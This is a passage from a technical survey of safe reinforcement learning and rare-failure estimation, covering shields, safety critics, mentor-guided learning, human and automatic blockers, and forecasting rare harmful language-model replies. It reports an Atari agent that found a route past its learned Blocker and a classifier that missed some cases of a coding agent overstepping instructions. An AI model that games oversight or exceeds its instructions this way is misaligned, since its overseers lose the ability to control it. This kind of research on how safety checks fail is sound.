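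These shields met their limits in tests that permitted violations in 1 to 50 percent of runs, while a shield based on the best single estimates often failed when data were scarce. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, so for the stricter limits the proof is better evidence than the experiments. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

Rare transitions cause a deeper problem, because a transition that never appears in the sample might have zero probability or just a small one, and no finite sample can show which. A common solution is to assume that every possible transition has a minimum probability, so that a large enough sample will probably reveal them all. But if the designer assumes a minimum of 0.001, the gate breaks that assumption in both versions. It would probably never appear in the sample, and the program could then conclude that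 it doesn't exist.

The table compares these guarantees and the sizes of the models:

| Work | Guarantee | What it requires | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | No violation ever | An abstraction that covers everything the environment can do | 602 (water tank) |
| Jansen and colleagues | No limit on total risk | Probabilities for the next ten steps | About 10¹², checked in pieces of about 10⁶ |
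| *Probabilistic Shielding* | Total risk within the limit | Known safety-relevant probabilities | 81 to just over 100,000 |
| Heck and colleagues | Total risk within the limit | A fully known model | 15 to about 87,000 |
| *Robust Shielding* | Total risk within the limit, with 95 percent confidence | Samples of every action in every state | 225 to 4,950 |

A safety model can be much smaller than the system it protects. The large Pac-Man board has about 10⁵⁰ states, but most differ only in which dots remain, and the dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. Leaving the dots out of the model reduces this to about 10¹² states. Even so, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes guarantees like its own as currently tractable only when the set of actions is finite and the states are either discrete or low-dimensional.

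The calculation is even harder when an agent cannot observe the true state. It has to track the set of states it might be in, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the work by building several local shields, each for a smaller part of the problem.

### The worst moment instead of the sum

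When states are continuous, as for a car or a robot, researchers often replace the winning region with a reachability value. Let h(s) measure how far state s is from breaking the safety condition, with positive numbers for violations and negative numbers for a safe margin. In a deterministic environment, where s′ is the state that follows action a, the value is

V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}

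The inner minimum means the agent acts as safely as it can. The outer maximum keeps the worst moment of the run, so V(s) is the worst violation from state s onwards under the safest policy. If V(s) is positive, no policy can prevent a violation. When transitions are random, the equation can use the worst possible next state. Starting with V = h and repeating the calculation removes states from the safe set round by round, as in the table for the fork.

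The emergency-braking example of Ma and colleagues has a simple solution. If h is minus the distance to the obstacle, then with full braking at 5 metres per second squared,

V(distance, speed) = speed²/10 − distance

When the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 30 metres from the obstacle, V is +10, so the car needs 10 metres more than it has. At the same speed but 50 metres away, V is −10, which leaves a margin of 10 metres.

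A maximum avoids two of the problems with discounted sums. A thousand safe steps cannot offset one unsafe step, and delay doesn't reduce the weight given to ruin. If ruin is certain in 1,000 steps and h is 1 at ruin, V is 1 today, whereas a discounted sum with γ = 0.99 would count that 1 as about 0.00004.

Learning V from experience is harder, because the equation has false solutions. Setting V to 5 in every state satisfies it whenever h never exceeds 5, so repeated updates may never correct a value that starts too high. One remedy adds a discount factor:

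V(s) = (1−γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}

This equation has a single solution, but that solution again depends on how far away the harm is. Suppose h is −1 until an unavoidable ruin and +1 from then on. The value k steps before the ruin is then 2γᵏ − 1, which at γ = 0.99 is negative when k is 69 or more. A state 69 steps from unavoidable ruin would therefore count as safe. Raising γ to 0.999 raises that threshold to 693 steps. The designer still has to know roughly how late the harm might come, as with a discounted cost limit.

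### A separate limit for each starting state

Some methods described as state-wise do not protect every state. Ma and colleagues require the expected discounted cost to stay within a limit d from each possible starting state, except those from which no policy could meet the limit. Under this constraint, safe starting states cannot offset a dangerous one, however many there are.

But the limit for each starting state still applies to an average over runs and over time. If every run of the gate example begins in an ordinary state, the new policy in version A meets a limit of 0.1. It would exceed that limit if runs could also begin at the gate, because the expected loss from there would be 0.99. The method therefore protects the gate only if the designer includes it among the starting states.

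Ma and colleagues train a neural network to predict the penalty multiplier λ(s) that each starting state needs. In theory, the multiplier's size shows how safe the state can be:

- A multiplier of zero means that the state meets the limit with room to spare.
- A finite positive multiplier means that the limit is only just met, and that a looser one would allow more reward.
- A multiplier that keeps growing means that no policy can meet the limit from that state. In practice, the designer chooses a large number to stand for infinity.

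This information is useful even where safety is impossible, because it shows which starting points to avoid. Ma and colleagues report fewer violations and higher average rewards than earlier methods achieved. They also state a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, the best state-wise policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy under an expected-cost limit. When every starting state can be made safe, the two rewards can only be equal, because the state-wise limits allow a subset of the policies that the expected-cost limit allows. Any gain in reward must then come from better training, not from the constraint.

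State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization, an extension of CPO, considers every step of the run instead of only the start. It adds the highest cost so far, M_t, to the state and charges the agent only when a new cost exceeds it:

increase at step t = max{c_t − M_t, 0}

If M starts at zero, its increases over a run add up to the run's highest cost. For example, costs of 2, 5 and 3 produce increases of 2, 3 and 0, which add up to 5. Because the maximum is now written as a sum, CPO's method for limiting sums applies. However, the guarantee limits the expected value of the maximum, which is an average over runs. In the gate example, the expected maximum is the probability of ruin, so for the new policy in version B it is 0.0001, the same as the ordinary expected loss.

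### How learned estimates bring averages back

Most systems are too complex for an exact safety calculation, so engineers train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate future cost or risk. Even if the constraint applies at every state, the critic is trained to minimise its average error over a sample of states.

Suppose a critic is perfect except that it predicts a risk of 0 for the ruinous action at the gate, when the true risk is 1. If every sampled visit to the gate includes that action, the mean squared error in version B is 10⁻⁷, and its square root is about 0.0003. Yet the critic's error is as large as possible at the only state where safety depends on it. A training set of a million steps would probably not include the gate. The network might still predict the danger if the gate resembles states in the data, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

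Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, show how much a guarantee can depend on a learned critic. Their method builds a budget shield without a model of the environment. The critic estimates the lowest achievable future cost of each action, and the shield mixes the agent's choices with the action the critic rates safest until the expected cost fits the budget. They prove a bound on expected cost throughout training that depends only on the critic's accuracy. But they measure accuracy by the largest error over all states and actions. A sample cannot reveal that error, and ordinary training reduces only the mean error.

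*ProSh* also limits expected cost by design. In its motivating example, a risky action has a higher reward than the alternative, and the best policy within the limit takes it half the time. A classical shield would block that action and lose the higher reward. This is a good reason to average when the cost is bearable, but not when the risky action leads to catastrophe.

The multiplier network has the same weakness as a critic. Instead of summing the penalties, Ma and colleagues average over starting states:

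mean over starting states of [−return(s) + λ(s) · (cost(s) − d)]

They prove that this leaves the ideal solution unchanged. The multiplier for any starting state with a positive probability can still grow without limit, so it can outweigh even a tiny probability. In training, though, λ(s) rises only when the program samples s or a state that the network treats similarly. If a dangerous starting state comes up once in 10 million runs, a million training runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time, and its multiplier would be whatever the network happened to predict.

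A conservative safety critic reduces the danger by deliberately overestimating risk. This helps with moderate errors, such as an estimate of 5 percent where the true risk is 8 percent. For the gate, the correction would have to raise an estimate of zero to nearly 100 percent. If the designer added that much to every estimate, the critic would reject every action. The correction therefore has to be larger in unfamiliar states, which requires some way of recognising them.

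### Wrong models and blocked actions

A shield calculated exactly from a model has no sampling error of this kind, but its guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game by counting any behaviour that the abstraction rules out as a win for the agent, so the shield makes no provision for such behaviour. If a burst of pressure let 3 litres per second into the water tank, opening the valve at 93 litres, which the shield permits, could raise the level to 102 within three seconds.

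Adding every conceivable event to the model makes the shield more cautious. In the smallest test by Heck and colleagues, a grid of 15 cells with slippery floors and a pit, an agent trained without regard to safety fell into the pit in 12.5 percent of runs when it had no shield. To prevent those falls, a classical shield allowed only 2 percent of the agent's choices. If the agent operates a machine that people need, blocking useful actions also does harm, and its operators may be tempted to loosen the shield or switch it off.

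A shield that allows a little risk gives the agent more freedom, but some failures remain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an agent on a slippery path beside lava, using shields with risk thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. Both shields prevented most falls and let the agent earn high rewards early in training, but a few violations still occurred. That is a good result in a simulation that can restart after a fall, but if the first fall is irreversible, the designer needs a stricter threshold or a safer path.

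Over-caution matters less when a shield has only a few actions to block. For the agent that looks after a company's records, a small model could track whether a second copy exists and which commands delete data. The shield could then block deletion of the last copy and allow almost all other work, however large the agent's neural network is. But it would not block a command that destroys the records if the designer had left it off the list of commands that delete data.

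## Catastrophic states that nobody has labelled

Like shields, cost functions and chance constraints cover only the harms that someone has thought to define. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) spells out the usual assumption that an unsafe state produces a cost signal or ends the run. This holds in a simulator because a programmer has made sure of it, but in the real world there may be dangers that nobody has thought of.

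An agent can't safely discover such dangers by trial and error. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. An agent that learns only from its own experience has no way to tell beforehand which is which, so it has to guess. Any safety guarantee therefore requires information from another source, though not necessarily a list of catastrophes.

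### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Learning theory usually measures an agent by its regret, its total shortfall compared with some benchmark policy. The standard guarantee is sublinear regret, which means the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero, but the total can still grow without limit.

Suppose an agent keeps improving, and its risk of catastrophe in round t is 0.01/√t. Its total risk over T rounds is then about 0.02 · √T, and its average risk is about 0.02/√T:

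| Rounds | Average risk per round | Chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0019 | 83 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 14 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | about 2 in a billion |

By the usual standard this agent is learning well, yet it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

When harm is irreparable, the agent needs subconstant regret, which means that total regret goes to zero as T, the planned number of rounds, grows. Total risk can't shrink as the rounds go by, but the agent can take less risk per round when more rounds are planned. With a million rounds ahead, it might keep its risk to 10⁻⁹ per round, for a total of 0.1 percent. With 100 million ahead, it might keep it to 10⁻¹² per round, for a total of 0.01 percent.

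### Learning from a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study when an agent can achieve this. In each round, the agent observes an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's regret is

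(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

The agent should bring this close to zero while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. This makes the problem harder, but it also means the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on any definition of catastrophe. The positive results hold for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

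The main assumption is local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

In other words, advice about one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and L sets how quickly it becomes unreliable.

Local generalisation alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks a sublinear number of questions, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the safe action in another.

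For example, suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 equal sections and 1,000 questions, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and L equal to 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. Over all those rounds, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

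The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in a class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. If it is finite, and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region, the following method achieves subconstant regret:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of candidates that would have acted differently.
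2. In each round, it picks a candidate at random according to the weights and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
3. It finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took the same action. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks for help. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. If L is 1, a thousand mistakes, each at a distance of at most one millionth, add no more than 0.1 percent to the total risk.

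This method can work at the gate however rarely the gate comes up, and nobody has to tell the agent that the gate is dangerous. If the chosen policy proposes the ruinous action and the mentor has never taken that action in a similar situation, the agent asks in both version A and version B.

### When actions change what comes next

This model evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend it to Markov decision processes in which actions can have permanent effects, nobody resets the agent, and the agent must also earn reward. Regret now compares the mentor's run with a separate run by the agent from the same starting state. An agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven therefore has high regret, even if it acts as well as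 possible once in Hell.

The proof first converts a learning algorithm that receives the correct action in every round into one that learns from occasional questions. It then adds the similarity check so that the algorithm avoids catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Because the guarantee covers every admissible payoff function, it covers one that measures how far the agent's movements between states differ from the mentor's. If the total difference is small, the agent and the mentor visit much the same states.

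The reward guarantee is weaker than the safety guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on total added risk. An added risk of 0.001 over a million rounds therefore allows an expected shortfall of about 1,000 points, or 0.001 per round. The average shortfall would be the same if one run in a thousand fell into a trap at the start and earned nothing while the others matched the mentor. Only the separate bound on added risk limits how often such traps occur.

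Both the added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this comes to about 3 percent after a million rounds when n is 1, but 53 percent when n is 10. Reaching 1 percent when n is 10 would take 10⁴⁴ rounds. The agent starts with no data, so it has to cover the whole space with questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial data set could improve the bounds considerably, and they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

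### A safe mentor, a known class and a useful distance

The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they have little value if the mentor is careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence on how careful people are. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user to approve commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

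The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check in place of manual approval. The mentor model also differs in that the mentor chooses an action instead of approving one, and the agent should consult the mentor less often over time. These differences may help, since in ordinary use people rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Still, a refusal rate of 17 percent among people who had seen few requests suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

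The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Nobody can confidently write down such a class for a human expert. Enlarging the class to be safe makes it more complex, which weakens the bounds and makes the calculation much harder. The 2025 algorithm replaces the class with a finite set of representative policies. The standard bound on the size of that set is (41 · T)^d, where T is the number of rounds and d is the VC dimension. For a million rounds and a dimension of only 10, the bound is about 10⁷⁶ policies.

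The hardest assumption to meet is that states close together are similarly dangerous. Deleting one of two copies of a file and deleting the only copy may look almost the same to the agent. If the two situations are 0.01 apart and the action is harmless in one and ruinous in the other, L must be at least 100. If the mentor has often deleted duplicates, the agent will probably treat deleting the only copy as familiar and go ahead.

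Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. They argue that a good description of the situation would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. The agent needs only the distances, not the description itself. But a distance measure that reliably separates safe situations from catastrophic ones already contains much of the knowledge that a list of catastrophes would supply.

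Existing detectors don't provide a distance that reliably separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance between its internal features could pick out dogs. The method scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them in much the same way. Larger models trained on more varied images also failed to separate some unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The features that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar image did worse on other kinds, so an engineer can't choose the best features without knowing which kind to expect.

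*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. It confirms that perfect detection is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, but proves that detection can be learned under certain conditions when they don't. It also suggests that detectors may do well on benchmarks partly because the test inputs are "average-case" samples. A detector, like a learned safety critic, may therefore still miss a rare catastrophic input.

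### Human intervention in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (2017) took a more direct approach, in which a human overseer specified the unsafe set by example. It defined a catastrophic action as one the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. For about four hours, the overseer watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game, blocked catastrophic actions and substituted safe ones. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over the overseer's role for the rest of training.

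In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that had earlier been rewarded for causing the catastrophe. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed badly. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer instead. The Blocker probably failed to block this because the position was unlike anything in its training data. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker,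 which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An average error rate on past data is a poor guide to a blocker's reliability because an agent that gains from the errors will search for them.

Training agents with a large penalty but no blocking didn't work either. They kept causing catastrophes, because a network can forget dangers it rarely encounters. After one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

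The researchers estimated the human labour as

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The ratio of 166 was low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes constantly. If the agent had already learned to avoid them, the ratio would have been about 100,000 and labelling would have taken about 110 days. In the gate example, with the same figures and an agent that attempts the ruinous action whenever it can, collecting 120 examples would take about 11 days in version A and 30 years in version B. Human labelling therefore has the same weakness as an average, because the overseer sees less of a danger when it is rarer.

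### More recent ways to intervene

Work on robots has since tried to reduce the need for constant supervision. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a method called HIL-SERL, in which people correct a robot often at the start of training and less as it improves. The paper recommends saving human attention for moments such as just before an irreversible contact or in a state the robot has not been trained for, but this still requires a way to recognise those moments.

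*UniIntervene* (2026) trains a module to decide when a robot needs correction. The module responds to a lack of progress, so it mainly saves time and might not react to a robot that is making steady progress towards a disaster. *UniIntervene++* (2026) also automates the choice of correction and the decision to return control, while keeping human takeover as a backstop.

Anthropic's automatic check for software agents is similar to the Blocker but works at a larger scale. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a language model compares each action that could do serious damage with more than twenty written rules, such as a ban on mass-deleting cloud storage, and with what the user has asked for. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions,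 the check missed 17 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A list of dangerous actions wouldn't have fixed this, because one user may want a deletion that would be a disaster for another. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Holding back without a mentor

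Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask but can choose to do nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

Caution is provably necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Caution also has provable limits, because if every input is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would be worthwhile.

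Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever an input is further than ln T from the most familiar one, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that distance is about 14. Within it, the algorithm tries the policy in each small area and stops there once acting has proved harmful. The average regret goes to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the agent still learns from bad experiences, so these have to be bearable. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable under all conditions, since enough later rounds can make up for any loss. They also assume that inputs are independent, that the agent knows how fast rewards can change, and that doing nothing is always safe, which is untrue for a car in the middle of a motorway.

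Language models can follow a rough version of this advice. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that had unclear instructions and involved tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. In one condition, they told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Just mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17.

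The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Another language model assigned the safety scores, and they are averages, so they don't measure how often the worst outcomes still happened. Still, the instruction took almost no effort to add, and it didn't list any catastrophes.

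### Divergence limits as an alternative to a list

Supporters of divergence limits can argue that a cap on the maximum ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's already protects against disasters nobody has imagined. A trusted reference policy contains a great deal of unwritten knowledge about what not to do. If it almost never causes some disaster, the cap keeps that disaster rare under the new policy too. The cap doesn't require a mentor on call or a measure of similarity.

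A limit on the maximum ratio has this advantage over a cost function, and a chi-squared limit has it to a lesser extent, but an average KL limit does not. However, a strict cap restricts rare good actions as well as rare bad ones. If the reference policy almost never uses a better way of repairing damaged records, the new policy can't learn to use it regularly, whereas a mentor could approve it the first time the agent asked.

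The reference policy must also have been safe in the situations the agent now faces. *Trial without Error* warns that a policy trained to imitate people can take unsafe actions wherever it differs from them, and that further reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator addresses this, but it too needs a mentor.

Suppose a company moves its records to a new system, where a routine clean-up command now erases the only copy. The reference policy has always run that command and the new policy runs it too, so every divergence between them is zero. A mentor who knew about the move would stop the agent, but only if the agent noticed a change and asked.

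## Whether a very small failure rate can be measured

An engineer can know which outcome is catastrophic without knowing how often it will happen. Limits on expected cost, CVaR and the probability of failure all apply to quantities that engineers can't observe directly and have to estimate from runs.

### The rule of three

If each run fails independently with probability p, all of n runs succeed with probability (1−p)^n. After a test with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean test would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

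(1−p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a thousand runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs if there are no failures, and about 4.7 million if there is one.

The test also has to be much longer than the period of use it covers. Showing that the chance of any failure over a lifetime of N runs is below L takes about 3N/L test runs without a failure. If L is 1 percent, that is 300 times as many runs as the system will make in use.

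In the gate example, one test covers the limits on the probability of ruin, the expected loss and CVaR, because the last two follow directly from the first. If losses have no known maximum, runs without a failure bound only the probability of failure. A failure that costs 10 billion and happens on average once in 10 million runs adds 1,000 to the mean loss per run, but a test of 3 million runs would have about a 74 percent chance of not producing it.

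The rule also applies only if the policy stays the same, but training changes it at every update. In the gate example, changing behaviour in one state can make ruin nearly 1,000 times as likely, so a clean test of the old policy is little evidence about the new one. Certifying every policy across 1,000 training updates would take 3 billion clean runs. Testing only the final policy takes fewer runs but provides no assurance about the policies used during training.

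If engineers retrain and retest after each failed test, a bad policy may also eventually pass by luck. A policy with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million test runs without failing. If engineers test 14 such policies, at least one is more likely than not to pass.

### Aiming tests at likely failures

Random testing spends most of its runs on situations that are not dangerous. An engineer who knows about the gate in version B could start the agent there instead. After 300 clean trials, the rule of three limits the probability of the ruinous action at the gate to 1 percent. A run reaches the gate with a probability of about 0.0001, so the probability of ruin per run is at most about one in a million. Random testing would need about 3 million clean runs to establish the same limit. Starting at the gate works only if the engineer knows how often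 runs reach it and can stage it realistically enough that the agent acts as it would in use.

Importance sampling is a general form of this idea. The tester draws situations x from a distribution Q in which failures are more common than under the real distribution P, then weights the results to correct for the difference:

failure rate = mean under Q of [P(x)/Q(x) · failure(x)]

Here failure(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. If half of the test runs contain the gate, instead of one in 10,000, each ruin counts as 0.0002 of a failure. A hundred test runs of the new policy would contain about 50 ruins, which gives an estimate close to the true rate of 0.0099 percent. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every failure that P can. But if Q makes some failures too rare, most tests will miss them and give an estimate that is too low.

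In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues looked for a good Q without knowing the failures beforehand. In their tests, an agent failed if the simulated car it drove hit a wall or the simulated humanoid it controlled fell over. A typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 300,000 episodes, about as many as in its training, would include no falls about 6.5 percent of the time.

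Their method trains a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. To search for a failure, the program draws many starting conditions and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it favours risky starting conditions less strongly and corrects for the selection. The table gives the number of episodes each task needed, with medians over five agents for the search:

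| Task | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In the median case, guided search needed 198 times fewer episodes to find a failure in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The reduction was smaller for estimating the failure rate, at 14 and 34 times, because a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure, not just the first one found.

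The method relies on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. That doesn't hold in the gate example, because the reference policy almost never takes the ruinous action and the danger appears only with the update. A search that finds no failures also doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

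### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model produces an output that is too rare for random sampling, given an exact description of the input distribution. They used small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model outputting a particular next token, with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model.

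Two methods for estimating the probability of a rare output use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the output. Another method splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, so it can give an estimate without finding any input that triggers the output. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but sometimes such inputs are impossible to find in practice. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of a secure cryptographic hash function, although the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

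In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same test and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. The earlier comparison had adjusted such zeros using the true probabilities, which an engineer would not have in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

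One method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the samples that reach each threshold pass it, the probability of passing eight thresholds is 10⁻⁸. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more between tokens. It also samples from a fitted distribution of activations, so its estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor. Recombination did better when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, because it tended to overestimate.

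Splitting requires a score that rises as failure approaches. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used reply length as that score to estimate how often models produce excessively long replies. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and they warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use. At the gate, the loss stays at zero until ruin, so splitting on the loss would have no intermediate levels.

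Replies to a single prompt also vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

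One method estimated the probability of rare harmful replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It altered the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then used importance weights to correct for the change. However, each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. In one case, rephrasing the request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable way to judge whether a reply is harmful.

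### Extrapolating from near misses

A prompt that receives a harmless reply may still have had a 1 percent chance of receiving a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It is useful to engineers even when a test contains no failures.

The same measurement would help at the gate. In version B, the reference policy causes ruin once in 10 million runs, but it reaches the gate once in 10,000. An engineer who can read the policy's action probabilities needs only one visit to the gate to learn that the ruinous action has probability 0.001. A test of 1,000 runs would still probably never reach the gate, and it would then find no risk of immediate ruin, because that probability is zero everywhere else.

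Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast the most dangerous prompt in a deployment much larger than the test. They first convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores approximately follow

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the worst score among n prompts, they extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the extreme-value distribution it is based on.

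For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −8 to −6, and extending the line shrinks it by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.00003 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.0004 for the worst of 100,000.

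In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, asking how to make it. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, or of a revealing keyword within it. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

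The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so depends mainly on ordinary prompts. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10:

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
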